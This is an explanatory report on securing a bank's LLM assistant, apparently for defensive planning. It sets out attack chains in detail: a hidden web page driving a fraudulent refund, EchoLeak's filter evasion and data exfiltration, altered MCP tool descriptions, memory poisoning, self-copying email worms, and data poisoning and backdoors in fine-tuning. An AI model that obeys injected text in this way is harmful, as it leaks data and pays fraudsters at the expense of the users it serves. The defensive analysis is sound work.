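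In December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which explains this weakness. It gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. If a candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, the model may follow that instruction.

David C considers it dangerous to compare this flaw to the similar one in databases, because programmers can fix the database flaw completely. In a database attack, the attacker types a command into a field meant for a name or an address. Programmers prevent this by sending their own command and the user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

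### From a web page to a refund

Security researchers call a similar problem the confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to the folder that held a company's billing records. Users could tell it where to save its output, and when one of them named the billing file, which they had no permission to change, the compiler overwrote it.

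At the bank, the same thing could happen in six steps:

1. A fraudster publishes a page about card fees abroad, with extra text that human visitors cannot see.
2. A customer asks the assistant about a $30 fee, and the web search returns the page.
3. The application places the page in the context. The hidden text imitates a bank procedure and supplies an amount of $400 and the fraudster's account number.
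4. The model writes a refund request with those values.
5. The payment system confirms that the request came from the assistant's account, which may pay refunds, and sends the money.
6. The result returns to the context, and the model tells the customer that the refund is complete.

The fraudster never contacts the bank, and the customer has only asked an ordinary question. A dishonest customer could also publish the page himself, ask a question that leads the assistant to it, and have the money sent to his own account. In the chat log, his question would look innocent and the transfer would look like the assistant's mistake.

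The payment system checks who sent the request but not whose wishes it reflects. In Tallam's design, an agent has only the rights that everyone in the chain of delegation holds, so a customer who can't send $400 of the bank's money to a stranger couldn't do it through the assistant either.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation also uses the term "confused deputy" for a flaw in how some intermediary servers handle logins, which can let a malicious application gain access without the user's proper consent. This flaw is a conventional programming problem with known countermeasures. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no equivalent fix.

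### EchoLeak

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. The attacker only had to send an employee one email, and the employee didn't have to open it or click on anything.

The researchers got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions by addressing the email's instructions to the human recipient and not mentioning Copilot or AI. They also covered many common work topics in the email, so that Copilot's search would probably retrieve it when the employee later asked about one of them.

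Copilot then had the email and the company's confidential documents in the same context. The email's instructions led the model to pick out the most sensitive information and add it to the end of a web address. If the employee's browser requested that address, it would send the information to the server.

Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The researchers used this format for an image, which a browser fetches automatically. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but the researchers found that a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list would fetch an outside address on request. The data therefore left through Microsoft's own service, which acted as a second confused deputy.

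Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers. EchoLeak showed that the attack works, but Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. The attack only needed Copilot to display an answer, not to send an email or call a payment system, so a bank that removed every plugin that can act would still have to control the links and images in its assistant's replies.

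### Malicious and altered plugins

A plugin's author can attack the model without planting a web page, because the application puts the plugin's description straight into the context. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for WhatsApp messages and to a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent to hand over the user's messages. The malicious server had presented a harmless description at installation and changed it after the second use, so a review at installation would have found nothing wrong.

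MCP lets servers change their tools over time. It recommends that they notify applications that have asked to be told of changes, but an attacker can ignore this. The NSA warns that a server the user has already approved can often gain new abilities without anyone approving them. The bank could store a fingerprint of each tool's description and disable the plugin when the description changes. That would not detect a change in the plugin's code, such as a new line in the email plugin that copies every message to a stranger. To prevent this, the bank could review the code and run that exact version on its own machines, but it would also have to review every update.

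Two servers may also offer tools with the same name, such as "search", and an application that confuses them could send a customer's details to the wrong server. The specification recommends adding the server's label to each tool name.

A legitimate plugin is also dangerous if it has too many permissions. The GitHub server had access to all of a user's code repositories, private and public, so malicious or compromised tools could copy private material into a public repository.

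The largest documented case of malicious plugins in early 2026 involved OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer. Users extended it with "skills", packages of instructions and sometimes code, from a public site called ClawHub. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. In February 2026, the company Koi Security reported that it had checked 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. Of these, 335 included instructions to install a supposedly required program, which on Apple computers was malware that steals passwords and other data.

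That attack mainly deceived people rather than the model, and Koi Security's count of packages doesn't measure how many people fell victim. Still, the attack shows how quickly attackers can fill an open marketplace. The NSA recommends choosing actively maintained projects, auditing their code and keeping an internal register of approved servers. This is little work for the bank, which needs only two plugins, but a company that lets every employee add connections would have much more to check.

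### How often injections succeed

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. The security company Gray Swan tested the model in 37 scenarios, using 1,804 attacks that people had submitted to public competitions. The attacks were meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

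| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer | – | – | 9.2% |
| Most other developers' models | – | – | 24–53% |

With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. The bank's assistant calls tools, so the 0.0% figure is the most relevant to it.

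Gray Swan ran the test, but Anthropic chose which results to publish. It left out models that the competitions had targeted, because attackers had tailored their attempts to those models. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to injection, while other developers' models may have had some. Separate filters for dangerous subjects redirected 23% of the attempts against Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This made little difference, since attackers succeeded in one of 1,653 attempts against the older model and four of 5,471 against Fable 5.1 itself.

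The number of attempts can change the picture completely. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an attack success rate of 4.7% for one attempt against Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but the measured rates rose only to 33.6% and 63%. The gap suggests that attacks succeed within a few attempts in some scenarios and fail many times in others.

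Attack success rates varied even more for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

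Scores also depend on which attacks are in the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 withstood all attacks in 129 browser scenarios. On an earlier version of Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate against it was 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September, with nine new scenarios, 670 new attacks and somewhat different settings, the rate was 4.8%.

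Even a very low success rate can matter at the bank's scale. If the fraudster's page reached 5,000 chats and each had a 0.1% chance of producing a false refund, he could expect five refunds. The failed attempts would cost him almost nothing, since he pays the same for the page however many assistants read it.

### Training models to resist

Developers can lower these rates by training a model on tasks in which documents contain stray commands and rewarding it for continuing with the user's request. They can also add filters around the model. Anthropic, for example, inspects tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In its programming tool Claude Code, it also checks the actions the model proposes and blocks dangerous ones. An attack has to pass both checks. If each missed 5% of attacks independently, only 0.25% would get through, but both checks may well miss the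 same harmless-looking text.

This approach makes the assistant only slightly less useful. The assistant keeps all its plugins, and the bank doesn't have to redesign anything. But the model may learn to ignore every command in a document, which would make it no help when a customer forwards a letter from an insurer and asks it to follow the instructions.

A defence that does well in tests may still fail against an attacker who studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Gray Swan's attacks came from competitions against other models, so an attacker targeting Fable 5.1 specifically might do better than the table suggests. David C is particularly wary of filters that search for known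 phrases, since an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

The bank can instead assume that some injections will succeed and restrict what they can do. One way is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the rights it needs. The refund plugin accepts any account number and amount, but a fee refund needs neither. If the plugin accepted only a fee's reference number, the payment system could look up the fee and return that exact sum to the account it came from. The payment system would also have to check that the fee belonged to the customer in the chat. The fraudster's page could then cause, at most, a fee to be refunded to the customer who paid it. The assistant could no longer offer $50 as an apology for poor service, so staff would have to handle those payments.

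David C passes on a broader rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, once the assistant had read an outside web page, it would lose the refund plugin for the rest of the chat. The rule is simple and doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but it makes the assistant much less useful. A customer who asked about the card company's rules and then wanted a refund would have to start again or wait for a member of staff. The rule would limit the email plugin even more, because anyone can write to the support address.

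Requiring human approval lets the assistant keep more of its abilities but takes employees' time. If 3,000 chats a month ended in a refund request and an employee spent two minutes on each, the checks would take 100 hours a month. The bank could require approval only above $100, though an attacker who learned the limit would request $99 to avoid review. The employee has to see the actual account number and amount, because the injected text that caused the request can also shape the model's summary of why the refund is justified. Asking the customer to confirm would catch a payment to a stranger but not a dishonest customer's payment to himself.

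*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that separates commands from data. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model extracts values from emails and web pages but cannot call any tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against fixed rules before every action.

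For the question about the $30 fee, the program might look up the fee, find the refund limit and, if the fee is below the limit, refund it. The fraudster's page could supply a false limit but could not add a step to the program. A rule that account numbers may come only from the bank's own records would stop the model from using the fraudster's account number.

This protection makes the system somewhat less capable. On AgentDojo, a set of realistic tasks that include email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. The design works poorly for requests such as "do what this email asks", where the steps depend on text that the planning model must not receive. A planted page can also still cause the model that reads it to produce a false summary.

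CaMeL also trusts the user's request, which suits a personal assistant better than one run by a bank. It protects customers from a stranger's web page, but a dishonest customer can still ask for a program that pays him. The bank therefore needs limits in the payment system whether or not it adopts CaMeL. It should first change the refund plugin to accept only a fee's reference number, because this costs less than any of the other designs and covers the most harmful case.

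### Whether the flaw can be removed

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way database injection can be, and that organisations should treat it as a permanent risk. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for it. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

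Attack success rates have fallen sharply since then, but this does not refute the argument. Separating commands from data protects a database by design, however clever the attacker is. A rate of 0.1% was measured against particular attacks, and a new attack may succeed more often. The lower rates do reduce the risk an operator has to accept for a given task. With a well-trained model and the narrower plugin, the bank can reasonably automate fee refunds. Automating transfers to new accounts is harder to justify, because one successful attack could empty a customer's savings.

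The bank should also log every tool call, including failed ones. Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works. If staff saw a series of refused refund requests after the assistant read the same web page, they could block the page before a request succeeded.

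## Attacks that pass from operation into training

AI systems need continual training on new data to stay current. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Generative AI Security* that this makes data poisoning and prompt injection a persistent threat. If the bank's staff block a false web page on 2 April, the model still keeps whatever it learned the day before from chats that repeated the page's claims.

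### Who can reach the weights, and who can cause an action

An analyst can make this claim precise by treating the architecture as a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows. The points are the people, stores and programs in the Japan AI Safety Institute's diagram, plus the bank's chat log. An arrow means data can move from one point to the next. A person can reach a point if a chain of arrows leads from the person to that point.

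The bank's main concerns are the weights, which affect every later answer, and the systems where the assistant can act, such as the payment system. Retrieval and plugins add arrows from web pages and incoming email to the context, and from the model's output to the payment system and the mailbox. Continuous fine-tuning adds arrows from the chat log to the fine-tuning dataset and from there to the weights.

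The table compares four versions of the assistant and three kinds of outsider: customers, web authors and people who email the support address. Each kind of outsider has two targets, which makes six possible openings. The table leaves out break-ins and the vendor's pre-training data, which web authors can influence in every version.

| Version of the assistant | Who can reach the weights | Who can reach an action | Openings |
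|---|---|---|---|
| Neither link | Nobody | Nobody | 0 |
| Retrieval and plugins only | Nobody | Customers, web authors, email senders | 3 |
| Continuous fine-tuning only | Customers | Nobody | 1 |
| Both | Customers, web authors, email senders | Customers, web authors, email senders | 6 |

The full system has six openings, two more than the four found by adding up the separate effects. The extra two are the routes from web authors and email senders to the weights. Their text enters a chat through retrieval or the email plugin, and fine-tuning then carries it from the chat into the weights, so each route exists only when both links are present.

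A web author's influence can pass from a web page into the assistant's context, its reply, the chat log, the fine-tuning dataset, and finally the model's weights. Because the weights affect the assistant's actions, the page could influence a refund in a chat where the assistant never retrieved it. Disabling the refund plugin whenever the assistant reads an outside page would not help in that chat.

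The graph shows which routes exist but not how often text gets through them. That frequency depends largely on three stores that keep text after a conversation ends: the agent's memory, internal knowledge and the fine-tuning dataset.

### The agent's memory

Suppose the bank lets the assistant save notes about returning customers. An attacker can exploit this by planting a document. The attack works if the document leads the assistant to save a false note, the application fetches that note in a later chat, and the model acts on it.

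In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured these steps separately on six models that were current in spring 2026. They hid instructions in 700 documents, including news articles, legal filings and code. The instructions told the assistant to remember something false about the user, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. To find wording that worked in many kinds of document, they had one model write candidates and another explain why some failed.

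The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the six models. The assistants saved the notes themselves, and a separate model chose which notes to fetch later.

| Step | Notes about preferences and beliefs | Notes about actions |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant saves the false note | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| The application fetches it for a related request | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| The model follows it on a related request, once fetched | 42–85% | 60–89% |
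| The application fetches it for an unrelated request | 3–8% | 13–18% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved each kind of note less often than the other models did. For related requests, the whole attack succeeded 41–74% of the time with preferences and beliefs, and 3–66% with actions. For unrelated requests, it succeeded at most 5% of the time, so a false note about file uploads would rarely affect a question about card fees.

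Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. This confirms that the weakness exists in real products, but it does not show how often a new attack would work, because they chose the 25 from attacks that had already succeeded.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked the effect of one planted instruction over a long series of tasks. The instruction appeared in a single tool result in the first task, and an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna then continued through the series using one of five memory systems. In the most demanding test, the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, and each series averaged 22 tasks. With the most vulnerable memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in only 5% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of the series. With another system, it never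 did.

The attack was stronger when the memory started empty and all the tasks were of the same kind. With one system, A-MEM, the agent obeyed the instruction in 19% of first tasks but 44% of later ones. The bank would therefore underestimate the danger if it tested only how the assistant reacts when it first reads a page.

The design of an agent's memory also affects how vulnerable it is. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of about 50% for memory poisoning, with higher rates for agents that read and write memory more readily. Yang and colleagues also cite a Microsoft report from February 2026 on people outside the laboratory manipulating AI memory for profit.

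The bank can easily delete a false note once it finds one. But memory programs often summarise or reword what they save, and *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a note can keep the attacker's meaning without any of the original wording. A search for the planted sentence would then miss the note.

The agent may also have copied the planted material into other notes. In the test with an empty memory, 63% of the A-MEM retrievals that returned planted material included at least one note that the agent had written or altered after the first task. In 13%, A-MEM returned only such notes, so deleting the original would have made no difference. Restoring the memory to its state before the attack is more reliable, but it loses every genuine note since then. A separate memory for each customer would at least confine a false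 note to one person's chats.

### Internal knowledge that the system writes itself

Some applications add to their own document store. The bank might index incoming emails so that the assistant can refer to them, or save good answers for reuse. A false refund limit could then spread without further help from the attacker, because the assistant could retrieve it and repeat it in a new answer that the application saves as another document.

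In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a worm that uses this kind of store to spread. A worm is a program or text that copies itself from one system to the next. Theirs is an email that tells the assistant to copy the email's instructions into its reply and add private information from other emails. For the worm to spread, the recipient's application must store the email, the search must retrieve it when the assistant writes another message, and the model must follow the instructions. The next recipient's application then stores the new message.

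The test used the mailboxes of 20 Enron employees, each containing 100 real emails and one copy of the worm. The assistant, based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote new emails, expanded drafts and answered messages. When it received 20 stored emails as context, about one in five of its replies and expanded drafts contained both the worm and private data.

The small mailboxes helped the worm a great deal because the assistant read about a fifth of each one every time. In a mailbox of 10,000 emails, the planted email would compete with far more emails for retrieval. The worm also opened with a paragraph about Enron, which made it resemble much of the company's email. In one comparison, the search retrieved this version four times as often as one that opened with a general greeting.

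The worm copied itself more reliably than searches retrieved it. In a separate test, Cohen and colleagues passed it through 20 mailboxes in a row, assuming that each search would find it. More than 90% of the copies worked up to the eleventh mailbox, and 40–80% still worked at the twentieth.

Whether such a worm grows or dies out depends on a simple product:

new infections = emails sent × chance that each carries the worm × share of recipients with a vulnerable assistant

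An infected assistant that sends ten emails, each with a 20% chance of carrying the worm, infects two others on average if every recipient has a vulnerable assistant. If only one recipient in ten does, the average falls to 0.2 and the worm soon dies out. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the conference version of this work, reports much faster growth, with each infected assistant compromising 20 others within one to three days.

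These were laboratory tests, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that they show such a worm is feasible but do not document one spreading through public email. Researchers have since extended the idea to more autonomous agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that spreads between OpenClaw agents, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes chains of three infections across different agent platforms.

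To remove the false limit from its internal knowledge, the bank has to delete the original document and every saved answer based on it. If the application recorded which passages it supplied for each answer, staff can trace the limit from one document to the next. Without that record, they have to search by meaning and may miss some copies. They cannot delete the copies that the assistant has already emailed to customers.

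### The fine-tuning dataset

Planted text must go through more steps to affect the weights. The assistant has to retrieve the text and repeat or obey it, a customer has to rate the chat, and the chat has to pass the bank's filters. Enough of these chats must then enter the dataset to change the model.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this whole chain. They studied a common way to train agents, in which a developer records one model browsing websites or using tools and trains a smaller model on the recordings. Their attacker could only place instructions telling the agent to send private information to an outside server, either in hidden parts of web pages or in the results of one tool. The attacker had no access to the recordings or the training program.

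| | Tool use | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples in the dataset | 200 of 4,000 | 1,242 of about 54,000 |
| Smaller model obeys the instructions before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Smaller model obeys them after fine-tuning | 100% | 92% |
| Tasks completed before fine-tuning | 23% | 1% |
| Tasks completed after fine-tuning | 44% | 16% |

The fine-tuned models were better at their tasks, so a developer who looked only at task scores would have released them. The web recordings had also passed two quality checks by other models. Boisvert and colleagues tried four safety models as filters. The best one for web data caught 69% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms, but missed more than 370. In another test, where they planted poisoned web examples directly, 225 were enough for the attack to start working.

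In this experiment, however, the instructions on the page were also the trigger. The researchers tested the smaller model by showing it the same text again. They showed that training had made it much more likely to follow that injection, but not that it would misbehave in a conversation without the text. At the bank, the attacker would have to keep the page online and get the assistant to retrieve it again.

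The recordings also came from agents collecting data in test environments, not from customers' chats, and nobody had to rate them. No published experiment appears to have followed planted text from a public web page through real customers' chats into the weights of a live assistant. The complete attack is therefore unproven, but it is plausible because there is evidence for the separate steps, including the earlier experiments with planted passages and votes.

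To restore an older checkpoint and retrain without the affected chats, the bank first has to identify those chats. It can do so only if its log records which pages the assistant used in each one. Looking for customers with suspicious ratings would not help, because the customers are innocent.

### The chance of success and the reach of one success

A long route gives an attack many chances to fail. Suppose the assistant retrieves a planted page in 5,000 of a month's 100,000 chats and repeats its false refund limit in 40% of them. Customers rate 2% of those chats, and a filter catches half of what remains. The chance that any one of the 5,000 chats carries the false limit into the dataset is

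0.4 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.4%

Filtering and sampling stop the other 99.6%, and about 20 false examples reach the dataset, which may well be too few for the attack to work. When Boisvert and colleagues planted examples directly in the tool-use data, 40 had no effect, 80 produced a 1% success rate and 100 produced 97%. But Souly and colleagues needed only 20 in one of their fine-tuning tests, so the bank can't rely on a fixed safe number. It is also unclear whether 20 examples a month for five months would have as much effect as 100 at once.

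The steps also depend on one another, which can make the attack more likely than the multiplication suggests. Customers may be more likely to give a thumbs-up to a reply that promises them a larger refund. Filters can also share a weakness. If three filters each miss 20% of planted text independently, only 0.8% gets past all three, but if they all miss the same 20%, the second and third add nothing. Singh, Pahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable*, make this point about repeating one filter at several stages. In their tests with poisoned text, attacks succeeded 26 percentage points more often when the checking model had no memory of earlier stages.

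An early success can make later ones easier too. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, simulated an agent that reads and likes posts on a social network. Each time the agent liked a planted post, the scores of similar posts rose, until the feed included planted posts too far from the user's interests to have appeared otherwise. The attacker published all the planted posts at the start and did not need to act again.

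Even so, most attempts to reach the weights will probably fail. They are still worth taking seriously because a false limit in the weights could affect every chat about refunds, including those in which the assistant never sees the page, while one in the context affects only a single chat. If the bank has 3,000 chats about refunds a month and takes six months to notice, one successful attack could affect 18,000 of them.

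The page in this example directly affects 2,000 chats in its first month (40% of 5,000). If the attack on the weights has a 1% chance of success, it affects 180 chats on average. It would need a chance of success above about 11% to affect more chats than the direct attack. The direct attack should therefore be the bank's first concern. Blocking the page ends that attack, but a changed model keeps giving the false limit, with no suspicious page in the context to alert the staff who investigate.

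The graph also shows where the bank could cut the route. If the bank's fine-tuning dataset excluded every chat in which the assistant had used a web page or an outside email, the two openings that require both links would close. The rule would also have to cover notes and saved answers based on outside text. Otherwise a false limit from a web page could enter internal knowledge in March, appear in an April chat as the bank's own information, and reach the weights in May.

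## Controls between the environments and the rules on systems that keep learning

The bank only needs to send chats from operation to training and a new model back. If it closes every other route, it can check both as they pass between the environments.

### Isolating the environments

In recommendation R12, ANSSI advises organisations to isolate the training, deployment and production environments from one another. Each should have its own network, accounts, passwords, and servers or hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines). Each should also have its own storage, or at least its own section of a shared store. This makes it harder for an intruder to move between environments. Different people usually work in each phase, so few need access to more than one environment.

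At the bank, someone who steals a support employee's password might read the chat log but could not edit the fine-tuning dataset or replace a checkpoint. ANSSI also recommends making the development environment as secure as production. The bank has good reason to do this because its training environment holds customers' chats as well as the weights.

Isolation does not stop a planted chat from entering training or a poisoned model from leaving it, because both use permitted routes. The bank needs further checks on both routes.

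### The April release, step by step

Suppose the bank moves its April training run from the 1st to the 15th and adds these controls:

| Date | Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Quarantine: rated chats wait in a store that the training program cannot read | Poison that staff discover before the run | Poison that nobody has noticed by mid-April |
| March | A record of where the text in each chat came from | Text from web pages and emails, if the bank excludes those chats | False votes from customers |
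| 1–14 April | Staff read a sample of the chats | Crude or numerous planted chats | A few planted chats that look ordinary |
| 15 April | A second person approves the dataset and the run | Secret changes to the dataset | Poison that the approver does not recognise |
| 16 April | The training environment signs the new checkpoint | A swapped or altered model file | Poison already in the weights |
| 16–17 April | Fixed tests and a search for backdoors | Faults in the answers to test questions, and simple triggers | Untested subjects and unusual triggers |
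| 20–26 April | Release to 10% of chats | Most of the harm from faults that staff can see | A backdoor whose owner waits for the full release |
| From 27 April | Full release, with the old checkpoint ready | Further harm, once staff notice a fault | Refunds already paid and data already leaked |

### From operation to training

The newest March chat is two weeks old when training starts. If staff discover a false web page within two weeks of its first use in a chat and remove every chat that used it, the page therefore cannot affect the new model. The delay also means that the model learns about a new card or a new kind of fraud two weeks later.

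To find those chats, staff need the records of origin. For each chat, the application should save the model version, a random code for the customer, and the address and a hash of every page, email or note it placed in the context. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published guidance on AI data security with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends keeping such records in a signed log that allows additions but no changes, so that an intruder cannot change a chat's records unnoticed.

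The bank can also use the records to exclude every chat that used outside text, directly or through saved notes and answers. If 600 of the 2,000 rated chats did, 1,400 would remain, which is probably enough to teach tone and the form of an answer. This rule does not protect against a customer who votes for answers that make false promises.

For that customer, the bank needs the limit on rated chats per account. *AI System Security* (Vallet, 2022), an article for the French data protection authority CNIL, recommends similar limits on data from any one person, internet address or region. It also describes a method that measures how each piece of data affects the trained model and rejects any that lowers its accuracy. This could take thousands of training runs for a language model, and it would miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged.

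Staff can also read some of the chats. If they read a share *s* of the dataset and recognise a planted chat with probability *r*, their chance of catching at least one of *k* planted chats is about

1 − (1 − *sr*)^*k*

The table shows the result if they read 5% of the chats, or about 100.

| Planted chats | If staff recognise every planted chat they read | If they recognise 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 78% |
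| 20 | 64% | 26% |
| 5 | 23% | 7% |

Sampling therefore works well against an attacker who needs a hundred votes but poorly against one who needs only a few. The bank's dataset is small enough to read in full, unlike that of an operator that trains on billions of tokens. Reading 2,000 chats a month at two minutes each would take about 67 hours, which is worthwhile if a bad model could cost the bank thousands of refunds.

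Comparing one month's data with earlier months can reveal a sudden change, such as a jump in highly rated chats about refunds. The joint guidance suggests that gradual changes are probably natural drift and that abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but an attacker could avoid causing an abrupt change by planting ten chats a month for ten months.

The last step before training is approval. In recommendation R10, ANSSI counts retraining and changes to datasets as privileged operations, which need approval, dedicated accounts and a dedicated workstation. The approver at the bank should be someone who did not assemble the dataset. If the approver signs the dataset's hash and the training program accepts only a dataset with that hash, nobody can add a chat afterwards without a new approval.

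### From training to operation

After the run, the training environment computes a hash of the new weights and signs it with a private key. The application checks the signature before it loads the weights. An intruder who replaces the weights on their way to production cannot produce a valid signature without the key, so the application rejects the replacement. The signed record should also include the hashes of the dataset, the starting model and the training code, so that staff can later trace what produced a faulty version.

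Test results need signatures too, since an attacker could otherwise change a fail to a pass. A signature protects a result on its way to the bank but doesn't help if the attacker controls the testing firm. The bank could guard against this by repeating a few of the firm's tests.

The tests should include a fixed set of questions with staff-written answers, so that the bank can compare April's model with March's and with the version it launched. The bank has to keep these questions out of the training data, or the model may learn the answers without improving elsewhere.

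If the model makes no false promises in 300 independent test questions about refunds, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. With 3,000 refund chats a month, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 30 false promises. The calculation also assumes the test questions resemble what customers ask, and an attacker will look for questions the test didn't cover.

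Backdoors are harder to find because the tester does not know the trigger. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible triggers of three tokens, far too many to try. But unlike someone who downloads a finished model, the bank has the chats the model learned from. If a customer planted a backdoor in March, its trigger must be somewhere in the March chats. The bank can list phrases that recur in those chats but were rare before, add each one to a set of ordinary questions, and look for large changes in the answers. This method would miss a trigger that depends on meaning instead of wording, such as any mention of a divorce. It also can't find a backdoor in the vendor's original model, whose training data the bank has never seen.

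Vallet recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment for checking whether retraining on production data improves performance. If April's model does no better than March's, the bank should keep March's, because releasing April's would bring new risk for no benefit.

A gradual release then exposes the model to real customers. If it answers 10% of chats for a week, it will handle about 2,300 chats, of which 70 concern refunds. A model that makes a false promise in 5% of refund chats would make three or four that week, compared with 35 if the bank had released it to everyone. There is a 97% chance of at least one false promise, but customers are unlikely to complain about being promised extra money, so staff have to look for false promises, for example by comparing the replies with the refund policy. A release to 1% of chats would produce only seven refund chats in a week, enough to reveal a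 broken plugin but probably not a changed policy.

If staff find a fault, they can restore the previous checkpoint. The bank should practise this and keep each checkpoint with its matching instructions and settings, because an old model may not work properly with newer ones. Staff also have to remove the faulty chats from the dataset, or the model may learn the same fault again in the next training run.

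Rollback works best when staff discover the problem early. If they learn in early July that March's chats were poisoned, the last clean model is the one from before the April run, and restoring it loses everything the model learned in three months. ANSSI recommends having a way to provide the service without AI. At the bank, employees could answer urgent questions while engineers rebuild the model.

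### Slow and fast retraining

In its guide, ANSSI advises against retraining a model directly in production (recommendation R21). It argues that most trained models don't need regular changes to their weights, and that training offline on selected and tested data lowers the risk of malfunction and poisoning. It accepts retraining at fixed intervals (such as monthly), when performance falls below a set threshold, or on demand. Each time, the new model should go through the training, deployment and production stages again, in the proper environment for each.

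The main argument for a faster cycle is that it also repairs faults sooner. If the bank finds on 28 April that its new model gives bad advice about a new card, the next regular release is a month away. An operator with a cycle of about five hours, like Cursor's, could deploy a corrected model the same day.

This argument is weaker than it seems for the bank. Rolling back removes a fault introduced by the latest release, and it requires no training. If the new card is the problem, staff can add a document about it within minutes. Fast retraining is most useful for faults that are in all the old checkpoints and that a document or an instruction can't fix, such as regularly misinterpreting a certain kind of request.

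Faster releases also help attackers. A five-hour cycle allows up to 144 releases in a 30-day month, so someone who adjusts an attack after each release gets up to 144 attempts instead of one. The bank's 2,000 rated chats a month would come to only about 14 per cycle, and an attacker who added 100 in one cycle would supply 88% of that cycle's data. Cursor has far more data in each cycle, though the poisoning experiments suggest that an attacker's share of the data is not the only thing that matters.

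The automatic checks can fit into five hours, if the operator has enough computing power. Suppose each test answer takes 10 seconds and the operator runs 50 copies of the model at once:

| Check | Time | Fits into a five-hour cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures, limits per account and automatic filters | Minutes | Yes |
| 5,000 fixed questions | 17 minutes | Yes |
| 1,000 suspicious phrases, with 20 questions each | 67 minutes | Yes, if data collection and training leave enough time |
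| Staff reading 100 chats | More than 3 hours for one person | Only with several people on every shift |
| A manual security audit | Days | No |
| A two-week quarantine or a one-week gradual release | Weeks | No |

ANSSI recommends both manual tests by trained auditors and automatic tests before deployment. A company that releases several models a day could not audit each one manually. It could audit one version a month and automatically compare each later version with the audited one. Comparing each version only with the previous release could miss a gradual decline, since a drop of 0.1 percentage points per release would add up to about 14 points over 144 releases.

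A fast cycle is easier to justify for a programming tool than for a bank, because the tool's users can quickly see and undo a bad edit. The bank should keep its monthly cycle and use rollback in emergencies.

### European Union law

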